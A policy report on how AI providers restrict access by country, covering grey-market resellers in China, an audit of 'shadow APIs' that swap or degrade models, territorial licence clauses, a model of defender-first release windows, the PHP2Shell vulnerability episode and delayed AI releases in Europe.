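People who can get around a provider's national limits on a closed model don't have to wait for an open-weight one. To enforce those limits, the provider has to work out which country each user belongs to. That could be the country where they are, the one where they live, the one that issued their passport or the one where their employer's owners have their headquarters, and no single check covers all four.

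### What each check can establish

Providers start with a list of countries where they do or don't offer a service. Even before Anthropic tightened its rules in 2025, companies in countries including China, Russia, North Korea and Iran could not use its commercial services, according to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). Providers also need ways to apply the list to each user.

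| Check | What it can establish | Whom it may wrongly exclude | Whom it may wrongly admit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoblocking | Where the connection appears to come from | A Canadian on a business trip to Shanghai | Someone in a barred country whose connection appears to come from elsewhere |
| Phone number, payment card and billing address | Roughly where the user lives | A recent immigrant without a local bank account | A resident of a barred country who banks abroad |
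| Government ID and selfie | Who opened the account, and their nationality if they show a passport | Someone without an accepted document | Anyone else who uses the account later |
| Ownership rule | Which companies own the customer | An engineer in Munich whose employer has a Chinese parent company | An employee of a barred company who signs up as a private individual |

Geoblocking is cheap and can be applied to every request, but the provider learns nothing about the person behind the connection. Identity checks give better evidence but are much more trouble for providers and users. Qian (2026), who studies the Chinese market for American models, reports that Anthropic asks for a phone number, a non-Chinese payment card and a matching billing address. In April 2026 the company also began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie, for certain uses or when its systems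 flag an account.

Checking only some users' identities is understandable, because a check that wrongly rejected one honest person in 100 would shut out two million people if it were applied to 200 million. Even a check that made no errors may not establish nationality, since a driving licence usually doesn't show citizenship. This helps explain why Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in June 2026.

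### Who owns the customer?

Until September 2025 a Chinese company could use Claude through a subsidiary in a country where Anthropic offered its services. Anthropic then barred organisations controlled by an excluded country, wherever they operate. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (Anthropic, 2025) says this includes any organisation more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such countries. Anthropic's main reason was that the Chinese government can force companies to share data or help its intelligence services. It also worried that these companies would use Claude's answers to train rival models.

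*US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (TRT World, 2025) reported that no major American AI company had publicly set a rule like Anthropic's ban before, and that the change could affect revenue in the hundreds of millions. Anthropic therefore seems to have expected to lose customers.

Ownership is often more complicated than the 50 per cent line allows for. If three Chinese companies each own 20 per cent of a Singaporean firm, they own 60 per cent together and the firm loses access, even if the three are rivals who never vote the same way. If one Chinese company owns 45 per cent and appoints most of the directors, the firm passes the numerical test but probably fails Anthropic's broader test of control. Chains of ownership are harder still to judge. A Beijing company might own 60 per cent of a holding company that owns 60 per cent of a German manufacturer.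 Multiplying the shares gives 36 per cent, yet the Beijing company can control both firms. Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain how to count such chains.

The rule works best on large customers, which sign contracts and have accounts that someone can inspect, and much less well on individuals. In the Heron example, the programmer whose employer has owners in the barred country would lose access at work, but the model's developer might never connect the programmer's personal account to that employer.

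### The resale market in China

*Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes resellers in China offering access to Claude and ChatGPT quite openly. In one Beijing office building, six of about 30 tenants were in this business, according to an occupant quoted in The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*. One building is not enough evidence to estimate the size of the national market.

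Sales on the shopping site Taobao provide some better clues. Qian's *How to Use Banned US Models in China* reports that in spring 2025 the most popular seller of Claude there had more than 50,000 transactions. Many buyers seemed to be computer science students. By 2026 the customers also included professors, hobbyists, professional developers, companies that used the models for internal work, and smaller resellers. Most of these customers want help with code or research, and few are likely to be building a rival to Claude.

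Buyers on China's grey market usually pay one yuan for usage that would officially cost a dollar. At the exchange rate in Qian's 2025 article, that is about 14 cents, a discount of 86 per cent. *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매* (안, 2026) puts the price at about 10 per cent of the official one. But in 2025 a genuine Claude Pro account cost these buyers about $27 a month, 35 per cent more than Anthropic charged. So the limit did make genuine access more expensive, and the discounted access is less reliable.

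The reseller can read and keep everything that buyers of the cheap version send, including a company's private code. Some Chinese developers told Qian that resellers make their real profit from these records, though she could not confirm that resellers systematically sell them. Buyers may also pay for more usage than they need, and they have little recourse if the service disappears. A student might accept these risks for help with homework, but a bank or a hospital would have good reason to refuse.

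The provider also loses information, because it sees the reseller as its customer and can't tell whether a request came from a student or a criminal. Closing the account may not help for long, since resellers can be running again within hours, according to Qian. She goes too far, though, in suggesting that the provider no longer controls how the model runs for these customers, because requests that really reach Claude still pass through Anthropic's filters.

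Governments could act against the resellers themselves, and Feldman and his co-authors think the US government already has the tools to do so. But most of the resellers are in China, and Qian finds that the Chinese government has little interest in stopping its developers from using American models, even though many resellers break Chinese rules on registering AI services.

### An audit of "shadow APIs"

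In *Real Money, Fake Models*, security researchers Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) checked which models were answering customers of what they call shadow APIs, because buyers can't easily check this themselves. These services sell access to well-known models through the seller's own accounts, get round official regional limits, and don't disclose where they send customers' requests.

The team began with papers accepted at two AI conferences in 2024. It found 92 projects that used language models through an API, 21 of which relied on at least one shadow API. By tracing these services through other projects' code, the team identified 17 services and 187 papers that used them, 116 of them peer-reviewed. Most of the papers' authors worked in places such as China, where providers restrict access. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17 services. Four of the services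 had shut down by the time the team finished writing.

The researchers then tested three popular services between September and December 2025. They bought access to eight models from each, for a total of 24 offers. Three models came from OpenAI, three from Google and two from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The team sent the same questions to the official and unofficial versions, three times each, and compared the answers.

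To identify the model behind each offer, the team used a fingerprinting program, which sends the model chosen questions and finds the known model with the most similar answers. In 11 of the 24 offers, the best match was a different model from the one advertised. Another three matched the advertised model but differed substantially from its official version.

Of the 11 mismatched offers, four appeared to supply a newer or stronger model than the one offered, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, and seven seemed to supply an older or weaker one. Four of the 11 involved DeepSeek's models, which Chinese customers can use legally, so national limits can't fully explain the swapping. Among the American models alone, 7 of 18 offers (39 per cent) failed.

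The fingerprinting program's error rate is too low to explain this result. When the team tested the program on services they had set up, it wrongly flagged an honest one 3 per cent of the time. At that rate, 24 honest offers would produce about one false alarm. A second method, which tests whether two sets of answers are likely to come from the same model, found a significant difference in 40 of 66 comparisons.

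The program is less reliable at identifying which model the seller used instead. It matched two offers of GPT-5 most closely to GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, yet they scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on a hard mathematics test. A model that small should have done far worse. The program may have misidentified the substitute, or the sellers may have switched models between tests.

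### Worse answers from the right model

The largest loss of quality came from offers that passed the identity test, with fingerprints that all matched the right model. Google's Gemini-2.5-flash answered 83.8 per cent of questions from a medical licensing exam correctly through the official API, but only about 37 per cent through the three unofficial services. On a legal test, it scored 40 to 43 points lower through those services. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the sellers saved money by reducing how much the model reasoned before answering, but they could not confirm it. All three services had nearly the same losses, so they may also share a supplier or a setting that the researchers couldn't see.

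Other results were much closer to those of the official models, with one service averaging only 2.6 points below them on the science and mathematics tests. The worst service averaged 9.8 points below, and fell 40 points behind on mathematics with Gemini-2.5-pro. Paying more did not reliably get better answers, although a comparison of 24 offers could easily miss a modest effect.

The audit is therefore evidence of both leakage and a loss of quality. Researchers in restricted countries used American models, or thought they did, in work that reached leading conferences, but many of them got a worse product and could not tell when. A programmer in a restricted country can run the code a model writes to see whether it works. But a doctor who asks about a drug may have no quick way to spot a wrong answer, and a researcher may publish results about one model that came from another.

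Some buyers may still accept the lower accuracy. If official access cost $1 a question and the model were right 84 per cent of the time, each correct answer would cost $1.19 on average. If a reseller charged 10 cents and its answers were right 37 per cent of the time, each correct answer would cost 27 cents. The reseller would be a good deal for anyone who can check answers easily, including an attacker who can try the code, but a bad one for a long task in which each step depends on the last. A ten-step task would succeed about 60 per cent of the time if each step succeeded 95 per cent of the time, but only about 20 per cent of the time if each step succeeded 85 per cent of the time.

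The team tested only three of the 17 services, so its figures may not apply to the rest. It found all 17 through academic work, and it did not test Claude, the model at the centre of the Chinese resale market. The 46 per cent is also a share of offers, and one offer may have far more customers than the other 23 combined.

### Licences that leave out a country

Some developers put national limits in the licences of models that anyone can download. The Chinese technology company Tencent (2025) licensed its 3D-generation model Hunyuan3D 2.0 for use everywhere except the European Union, Britain and South Korea. The licence for its image model Hunyuan Image 3.0, released in September 2025, excludes the same places.

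Meta's limits are narrower. Its *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* gives no rights to the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, to people who live in the EU or companies with their main place of business there. The same clause covers the multimodal versions of Llama 3.2. According to ptrdvn in *Is EU use permitted with THIS model?*, when a user asked whether it also applied to Llama 3.3, Meta's team pointed out that the model was text only. ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe* quotes Meta as blaming the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment".

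Tencent's test of who is European depends on where someone uses the model, while Meta's depends on where a person lives or a company is based. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* covers several cases, and the results can differ sharply from those under Tencent's test.

| User | Hunyuan3D 2.0 | Multimodal Llama |
|---|---|---|
| A hobbyist at home in Paris | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| The same hobbyist on holiday in Tokyo | Allowed while there | Not allowed |
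| A developer in the Paris office of an American company | Not allowed | Allowed for work |
| A customer in Paris using an American company's app that contains the model | Not allowed | Allowed |

Meta also lets an American subsidiary of a French company use the models, because eligibility depends on the subsidiary's own place of business. Anthropic instead goes by ownership, so it treats a German subsidiary of a Chinese company as Chinese.

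Tencent claims no rights in what people make with the model, but its licence also forbids using or displaying that output in the excluded places. A designer in Tokyo who made a 3D chair with Hunyuan3D and showed it to a client in Paris could be breaking the licence.

These clauses matter most to companies. A French firm that built a product on multimodal Llama would have to tell investors and customers that it had no right to use the model, so its lawyers would probably tell it to choose another one. An American competitor could still sell the same kind of product in France.

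A hobbyist who ignores a licence's national limits faces little risk of a lawsuit. Tencent, for example, would gain almost nothing by suing one in Hong Kong, where its licence requires disputes to be heard. But some people will still obey the limits, or at least worry about them. In *Hunyuan License?*, Arunderan asked other users whether someone in the EU could put videos made with Tencent's video model on YouTube or should avoid the model altogether. Developers can also have downloads blocked. According to Durner, in *Multi-modal Llama EU availability*, Meta had the download site Hugging Face block EU users from multimodal Llama 3.2.

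A criminal can ignore a territorial clause as easily as any other licence term. Such clauses may protect a developer from foreign regulators, but they do almost nothing to keep a dangerous ability out of a country.

Both companies have dropped the exclusions from some newer models. In July 2026, Tencent released its language model Hy3 under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that grants rights worldwide (Willison, 2026, *tencent/Hy3*). A user in the EU thanked Tencent's *Hy3* team for "removing the EU license blocks", though another user pointed to an older Tencent model that still had a block. Meta chose the same licence for its multimodal model Muse Glimmer in August (Hugging Face, 2026, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer*). Meta's older Llama models keep their limits.

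### Whom the limits stop

National limits on hosted models work best against large, visible organisations. A Chinese-owned manufacturer in Germany can't easily hide its owners, and it would risk exposing confidential designs if it sent them through an anonymous reseller. This partly serves Anthropic's purpose, since a government gains most from ordering large companies to hand over data.

The limits are much weaker against individuals. A student in Beijing can buy access for less than a student in Boston pays, if the quality is good enough. A criminal can do the same, and the provider's filters are a bigger obstacle to him than its country list. A foreign laboratory has to worry more about fakes, because mislabelled answers would spoil its training data, but it has the staff to test what it buys. A geoblock is unlikely to delay an intelligence service for long.

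Nobody outside the providers knows how much use gets past these limits, and the providers may not know either. Qian cites a report by Anthropic of one network with more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts. Together they would use 200 million tokens a day if each used 10,000, or 20 billion if each used a million. Qian also notes that Singapore had the world's highest use of Claude per person in April 2026. Some of that use may come from China, but Singapore is also a rich city with many technology companies.

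Counting resellers isn't enough to measure how well the limits work, because the number of people the limits deter matters just as much. If 500,000 people in China buy unofficial access and 10 million in total want to use Claude, the limits stop 95 per cent of those who want it. If only 600,000 want to use it, the same number of buyers would mean the limits stop 17 per cent.

Resellers' prices are a rough test of whether new checks limit access, because resellers should charge more if access becomes much scarcer. But Qian gives the same typical price of one yuan per dollar of usage in 2025 and in 2026, after both the ownership rule and the first identity checks. That suggests the checks did little to reduce supply, unless resellers kept the price down by supplying worse models. Providers could help settle this by publishing how many accounts they close for breaking country rules, how much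 those accounts had used, and how quickly similar activity returns.

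## Whether defenders gain more from a delay than attackers

A delay helps defenders only if they use the time to protect something before attackers catch up. It can also backfire, because a hospital that follows the rules may wait longer for a model than a criminal who buys a resold account. Commey wrote equations to weigh these effects against each other. Nobody has measured most of the inputs, so the equations can't be used to decide whether to release a particular model, but they do show which inputs matter.

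### Who waits longest

Commey considers three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as spy agencies and organised criminals, will make some effort to find a substitute for a model they can't get. Opportunistic attackers will use a dangerous model only if it is easy to get. Defenders are the many separate people and organisations that maintain and protect software.

The developer has four options. It can keep the model under controlled access indefinitely, give selected defenders a head start and then publish the weights, publish the weights immediately with safeguards, or publish them immediately with almost none.

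While the developer withholds the model, sophisticated attackers find substitutes at a rate λ_S and defenders at a rate λ_D. The average wait in years is one divided by the rate, so a rate of 2 means an average wait of six months. Each rate is the sum of the rates for every route to a substitute. If attackers could steal a model at a rate of 0.2, buy resold access at 0.3 and download a rival's model at 1.5, their total rate would be 2.

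When λ_S is higher than λ_D, withholding the model gives sophisticated attackers an advantage in access, because on average they spend less time without the capability. At Commey's illustrative rates of 0.95 for these attackers and 0.70 for defenders, an attacker has a 61 per cent chance of finding a substitute within a year, and a defender has a 50 per cent chance. Publishing the model would raise the chance of access to 100 per cent for both, a gain of 39 points for the attacker and 50 for the defender.

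That is not enough to justify publishing the weights. Opportunistic attackers rarely find substitutes, so publication would give them nearly the full 100 points. Sophisticated attackers may also get more out of the model than defenders do. In one of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the model is five times as useful to them, so publication helps the attackers slightly more. Nobody can recall the weights if the decision turns out badly.

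Sometimes an attacker already has a substitute. Suppose a foreign intelligence service has its own model as good as Heron. Withholding Heron would not stop that service and may leave hospitals without a tool they need, but it may stop thousands of petty criminals. Under Commey's equations, publishing Heron is better only if the extra protection and other benefits outweigh the extra crime and the risk of an irreversible loss.

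### What makes a head start work

For a defender-first window, Commey calculates the chance that a selected defender has protection in place before sophisticated attackers find a substitute and before the developer publishes the weights:

P = μ/(μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

Here μ is the rate at which the defender turns access into working protection, and τ is the length of the window in years. The fraction is the chance that the defender would beat the attacker if the window never closed. The part in brackets is the chance that either the defender or the attacker finishes before the window closes.

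If the window is six months (τ = 0.5) and attackers need 5.5 months on average (λ_S ≈ 2.18), defenders who need three months on average (μ = 4) have about a 0.62 chance of success. Defenders who need a year on average (μ = 1) have about a 0.25 chance. If Heron's developer gave forty organisations a six-month head start, about 25 would be protected in time in the first case and about ten in the second.

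| Defenders' average time to put protection in place | Six-month window | One-year window |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| 6 months | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| 12 months | 0.25 | 0.30 |

Doubling the delay adds little, because attackers will probably have a substitute by then. Halving the slowest group's repair time helps much more, raising the chance from 0.25 to 0.42. A developer whose chosen defenders are slow would therefore do better to pay for engineers than to extend the delay.

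The 5.5 months is the middle of the AI Security Institute's estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. But λ_S can be shorter or longer than this lag, because it depends on when attackers can actually use a substitute. A criminal with a borrowed account may have one on the first day, while a gang without the right hardware may need months after the weights come out.

The formula also assumes that attackers who have not yet succeeded have the same chance of succeeding each week, which gives them a 17 per cent chance in the first month. If their only route were a rival's model that came out exactly 5.5 months into the window, the chances of 0.62 and 0.25 would rise to 0.84 and 0.37. Anyone who uses the formula for a real decision needs to know which assumption is more accurate.

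### Each policy wins somewhere

Commey then compared all four policies by adding up their benefits and harms over time. The results depend on thirteen uncertain inputs, including the rates above, the amount of opportunistic misuse and the value of open access. Commey tried 2,048 combinations of values for these inputs and recorded which policy did best in each.

| Policy | Share of combinations it wins | When it tends to win |
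|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights with safeguards | 43.6% | Moderate misuse, and many independent defenders who add real protection |
| Defender-first window, then publish | 31.3% | More misuse, but enough value to defenders that publishing eventually beats permanent control |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | Severe misuse, and attackers who are slow to find substitutes |
| Publish with almost no safeguards | 6.8% | Too little misuse for safeguards to be worth the trouble |

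These shares depend on the ranges Commey chose and are not probabilities, because nobody knows which combination is closest to reality. When Commey widened the ranges, controlled access won 32.3 per cent of combinations, almost level with safeguarded weights at 33.4 per cent. With narrower ranges, it won only 7.7 per cent. Many results were also close. The defender-first window beat the next policy by a negligible margin in 118 of its 642 wins.

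The results for controlled access depended more on the level of opportunistic misuse than on how quickly attackers found substitutes. Controlled access was the best option in 25.3 per cent of combinations of inputs when attackers were slowest to find substitutes and 12.9 per cent when they were fastest. Its share rose from 2.5 per cent when opportunistic misuse was lowest to 38.2 per cent when it was highest. Even if spies will soon have a capability anyway, deciding whether to control access to it therefore still requires an estimate of what petty criminals would do with it.

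Commey's comparison covers only defender-first windows that end with published weights. Anthropic instead followed Mythos Preview with a public model that it runs on its own servers and can monitor and withdraw. This is less risky than publishing weights, so the results probably understate how well a window can work for a hosted model.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

Early-access programmes could measure μ, the speed at which defenders put protection in place, much more easily than anyone can measure λ_S. The best figures so far come from the first weeks of the Mythos Preview programme, which began in April 2026. Anthropic's update of 22 May, *Project Glasswing* (2026), says that progress used to be limited by how quickly people could find flaws, and is now limited by how quickly they can verify, disclose and patch them.

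The work on open-source software shows where the delays are. Build Fast with AI's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a blog post summarising Anthropic's results, gives how many flaws Mythos Preview flagged and how many security firms checked. A Cloud Security Alliance note, also based on Anthropic's figures, gives the number of reports and repairs.

| Stage, as of late May 2026 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Flagged by the model in more than 1,000 projects | 23,019 |
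| Checked by independent security firms | 1,752, of which 90.6% were real |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596, in 281 projects |
| Confirmed as repaired | 97 |

Maintainers had therefore repaired about 6 per cent of the flaws reported to them. Aspen Digital's figures from the same date show that they had repaired 14 per cent of the serious flaws, which may mean that they dealt with the worst ones first.

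The Cloud Security Alliance also calculates a repair rate below 1 per cent by comparing the 97 repairs with the more than ten thousand serious flaws found across the programme. That rate is misleadingly low, because the ten thousand include flaws in the partners' own systems, while the 97 repairs cover only the open-source projects that Anthropic reported flaws to. Organisations with enough engineers can fix flaws quickly. Mozilla fixed 271 in a single version of its Firefox browser, according to Build Fast with AI.

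The programme was also only 45 days old. If Anthropic had reported all 1,596 flaws on the first day, the 97 repairs would put μ at about 0.5, or an average of two years per repair. If it had reported them all two weeks before the count, μ would be about 1.6, or an average of just over seven months. Even seven months is much longer than the three months in the favourable example above, and it doesn't include the time people take to install a repair.

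Finding more flaws can even slow repairs. Barron (2026), in *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team*, reports that AI tools brought a flood of reports and proposed changes to the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that most websites use. Many were useful improvements but did not concern real security flaws, and someone still had to read and sort them. The PHP Foundation, which supports the language, temporarily took on an extra person to help.

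The US government is trying to speed up this part of the work. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house that checks flaws found with AI, ranks them and sends them to the people who can fix them. Commey notes that the announcement gave no figures for repair speed, so it is too early to say whether Gold Eagle has raised μ.

Publishing a repair also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed, then attack everyone who hasn't updated. On 17 July 2026 WordPress, a popular program for building websites, released an emergency repair for a flaw that let a stranger take over a site. Attackers were using the flaw about 90 minutes later, according to RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026).

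Some defenders got protection sooner than others. Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) says that the company, which sells protection for WordPress sites, gave paying customers a same-day firewall rule against the attack. Free users had to wait 30 days for the rule, though they could install WordPress's own fix in the meantime.

### The PHP emergency of October 2026

Three months later, the PHP language also had an emergency, over two flaws that could let an attacker run code on a server without a password. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that an audit had found one of them in 2024. At the time nobody knew how to take over a server with it, and the maintainers couldn't agree on a repair that wouldn't break other software, so the work stalled.

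In 2026 researchers at the security firm Calif, with some help from AI, worked out how to exploit both flaws. They reported the flaws on 11 August. OpenAI and the security firms Wiz and Trail of Bits found the same flaws in their own audits. When several defenders independently find a flaw, attackers with similar tools may well find it too.

The maintainers released the fixes on 21 October, 71 days after Calif's report. They had already given the fixes confidentially to the biggest web hosting companies, according to *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026). They had planned to tell everyone else on 22 October, but rumours began to spread on the 19th.

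Several people and organizations then broke or weakened the secrecy. Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack, and the PHP Foundation accused the software company Chainguard of releasing files containing the fix before the agreed time. *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) describes an anonymous post, leaked screenshots and a security firm that publicly confirmed the flaws. The maintainers released the fix a day early.

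Some attackers did not need the leak. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October, two days before the rumours. Whittaker thinks skilled attackers either stole the details or found the flaws themselves. This fits Commey's distinction between the two kinds of attacker, since secrecy held back the opportunistic ones longer than the most capable ones.

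After the fixes were released, the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts to exploit PHP2Shell by 22 October, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked, according to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported no widespread exploitation and no publicly confirmed break-in at a real organisation as of 26 October. Attacks had succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers, which the researcher had deliberately made easy to attack.

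That calm may not have lasted. According to the 4 November headline of Ferreira's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026), an attack using the flaws "ravages servers". On 19 November, Slashdot's *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (2026) described them as "widely exploited". Six weeks after the fixes came out, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the episode had been a real emergency or an overreaction.

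Giving hosting companies a head start probably prevented some break-ins, because one large host can protect many websites at once. But the flaws were also hard to exploit, and Whittaker attributes part of the good outcome to luck. If attackers had needed only 90 minutes, as they did with WordPress, the leak could have done much more damage.

Cisco Talos, a security research group, estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never receive a patch. Greig cites an analysis that found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions that the maintainers no longer update. If half of all systems can't be patched, the 0.62 chance in the earlier example falls to 0.31 for an average system, and a longer window would barely raise it.

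Software may remain vulnerable even after users install a repair. In November the maintainers fixed seven more critical flaws, one of which they had only partly repaired in October, according to *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026). A few days later, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported that another flaw had reopened the same route of attack.

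The PHP maintainers were delaying information about two flaws they already knew about. If an AI model were withheld instead, Heron's forty organisations would first have to use Heron to find flaws in their software, then write, test and install the repairs. If finding the flaws took a month and each repair took as long as PHP's, a three-month delay would end before anyone had installed a repair.

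### Biology has no patch

Commey writes that cybersecurity separates having a capability from having working protection "more cleanly than most domains". If Heron finds a flaw in a hospital's software, the maintainers can remove it, and attackers can't use it against updated systems. Protection is much harder to provide in biology. If a biology model shows someone how to make a virus more infectious, the weakness is in the human body, which can't be updated like software.

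A vaccine is the nearest equivalent to a software patch. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and British regulators authorised the first vaccine to have passed a large trial nearly eleven months later. Producing and distributing billions of doses took much longer. Defenders would also have to know which virus to prepare for, whereas a software company can search the code it already has.

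A six-month head start would therefore usually end before anyone had a vaccine. With an average of one year, the formula gives defenders a 0.25 chance, but only because it assumes some finish within weeks. For vaccines, the true chance is probably close to zero.

Other defences work against many diseases. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous virus, public health agencies can test sewage for early signs of an outbreak, and hospitals can stock masks and improve ventilation. These measures can take years to put in place, and most don't require access to the withheld model. So early access for defenders matters less in biology than in cybersecurity, and the total length of the delay matters more.

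A delay can also be worth having even if nobody uses it to prepare. Suppose publishing a model would add one percentage point to the chance of a man-made epidemic each year. Waiting two years would avoid about two percentage points of risk. A delay would reduce the risk of cyberattacks in the same way, but this matters less because hospitals can usually restore their computers, while deaths in an epidemic are permanent.

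Biological attackers face more obstacles after they get a model. They need a laboratory, materials and practical skill, and getting each of these takes time and gives the police or a DNA synthesis company a chance to notice them. These obstacles reduce the risk that any one model adds, but they reduce it less for a group that already has a laboratory and trained staff and lacks only the knowledge.

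In Commey's equations, a short head start is less useful when protection is slow, and severe misuse and irreversible losses favour controlled access over publishing the weights. All three conditions probably apply in biology. A developer could still let vaccine researchers use the model on the developer's servers, as OpenAI does with GPT-Rosalind, without ever setting a date for publishing the weights.

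Some software can't be patched either. A clinic may have a scanner that runs on a 2015 version of PHP and whose manufacturer has gone out of business. No head start will produce a patch for it, so the clinic has to disconnect the scanner from the internet or replace it.

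## What unequal release costs the people left out

People outside the United States have lost access to leading models in two main ways. Companies have held models back from Europe, mostly citing European law, and in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop serving foreigners. Companies' decisions to hold models back have been far more common, but the US order alarmed governments much more.

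### Late or missing in Europe

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the research centre GovAI, covers 375 language-model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11 per cent reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, compared with 7 per cent for Britain. Meta had the highest rates, about 26 per cent in the EU and 15 per cent in Britain.

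Europeans rarely had to wait for the best model. People in Britain never did, judging by Epoch AI's index of general ability. People in the EU waited 71 days for the web app of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus while it was the top-ranked model, but European developers could use it through the API as soon as American developers could.

A count of releases shows little about how much each delay mattered. It gives a minor model that never reached Europe the same weight as the best model arriving ten weeks late. It also leaves out other kinds of AI product. Fortune (2025) complained that Europeans were still waiting for OpenAI's video generator Sora, which a count of language models would probably not include.

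The delays have become less common. GovAI found no delays for public models in the first five months of 2026, perhaps because companies now have more staff handling regulation and regulators have explained their rules better. In that period, companies released several models, including Claude Mythos and GPT-Rosalind, only to selected users. GovAI suggests that American national security policy may now be a bigger barrier for Europeans than their own laws.

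### Why the companies held models back

GovAI found 68 cases of delay or non-release and attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation. Nine had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for a language. Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially its limits on training with personal data. It affected images, audio and live video more than text.

Britain had fewer delays than the EU, although their data protection laws are still broadly similar. GovAI attributes this to EU regulators enforcing the law more aggressively and taking longer to say how it applied to language models. The similarity of the laws makes the comparison useful, but it can't show how much of the difference is due to enforcement, because a company launching in the EU also has to deal with more countries and languages.

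GovAI worked from public sources and calls its attributions tentative. A company that isn't ready to launch may prefer to blame a regulator, particularly if it wants the law changed, while regulators have the opposite incentive.

A dispute in June 2026 shows how hard it can be to settle the cause of a delay. Apple said its new assistant, Siri AI, would not come to iPhones and iPads in the EU when it launched later that year. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, which makes the largest platforms give rivals access on equal terms. As Chan (2026) reported in *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*, Apple said the European Commission's reading of the law would force it to give rival assistants direct access to users' data without essential protections. A Commission spokesman replied that nothing in the law stopped Apple from launching, and that Apple had simply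 asked for an 18-month exemption.

Both accounts could be accurate. The law may allow the product but attach a condition that Apple doesn't want to meet. The law caused the delay only if Apple would have launched on time without it, and neither side's statement shows whether it would have.

GovAI's study also did not try to measure what Europeans gained in privacy. John Lidiard, who co-wrote it, wants officials to consider delayed access when they design AI rules, according to *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026). That is sensible, but officials would also have to count the privacy gains.

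GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU AI Act had delayed any model. The Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but regulators could not enforce them until August 2026, after GovAI's data ended. So far there is little sign that enforcement has kept models out of the EU. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found a published summary of the training data for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. If developers are releasing models without a required summary, that requirement isn't holding the models back. But four months of enforcement is a short time, and companies don't have to announce that they've dropped a European launch.

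### What allies lost in June

The June export order affected American allies as well as rivals. Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Security teams in partner countries also lost access.

The order created little inequality for most people, because Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. A programmer in Toronto lost and regained access to Fable 5 on the same days as one in Chicago.

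Access to Mythos 5 was much less equal. Even after Washington lifted the controls, only approved American organisations could use it, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. At the start of July, Anthropic was still working with the government to admit international partners. Allies therefore mainly lost time that their defenders could have used to look for flaws in their own systems.

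The immediate damage was probably small, because Fable 5 had been public for only three days and customers could still use Anthropic's other models. In India, *Tech experts pitch for Sovereign AI as US blocks access* (2026) reported "no direct impact yet" the day after the order. A similar order against a model that hospitals and banks had used for a year would do far more harm. The research firm Gartner warned customers that the June order probably wouldn't be the last of its kind.

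Chatham House also worries that foreign safety institutes may be unable to test the leading models. Other governments would then have to rely on what Washington and the developers choose to tell them, and fewer people would be looking for dangerous behaviour.

### What governments said and what they did

Politicians reacted within days. Canadian prime minister Mark Carney said, "It is never a good idea to have one option," according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*. French president Emmanuel Macron said France and India were exploring closer cooperation on AI, according to *National Security vs AI Access* (Kapoor, 2026). Neither statement included a commitment to buy or build anything.

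In early June, before the export order, the EU launched a "tech sovereignty" initiative to expand European data centres and chip production. The order therefore can't have caused the initiative, though the shutdown may have made it easier to defend.

The debate went furthest in India, Anthropic's second-largest market. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*, described calls for a fund of ₹500 billion a year (about $5 billion) and for greater use of open-source and Chinese models. The government asked its policy think tank, NITI Aayog, to find the gaps in India's AI strategy, according to Kumar, in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*. NITI Aayog's recommendations could lead to a bigger version of the IndiaAI Mission, which the government launched in 2024 with about ₹104 billion. The ₹500 billion fund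 would spend nearly five times that every year.

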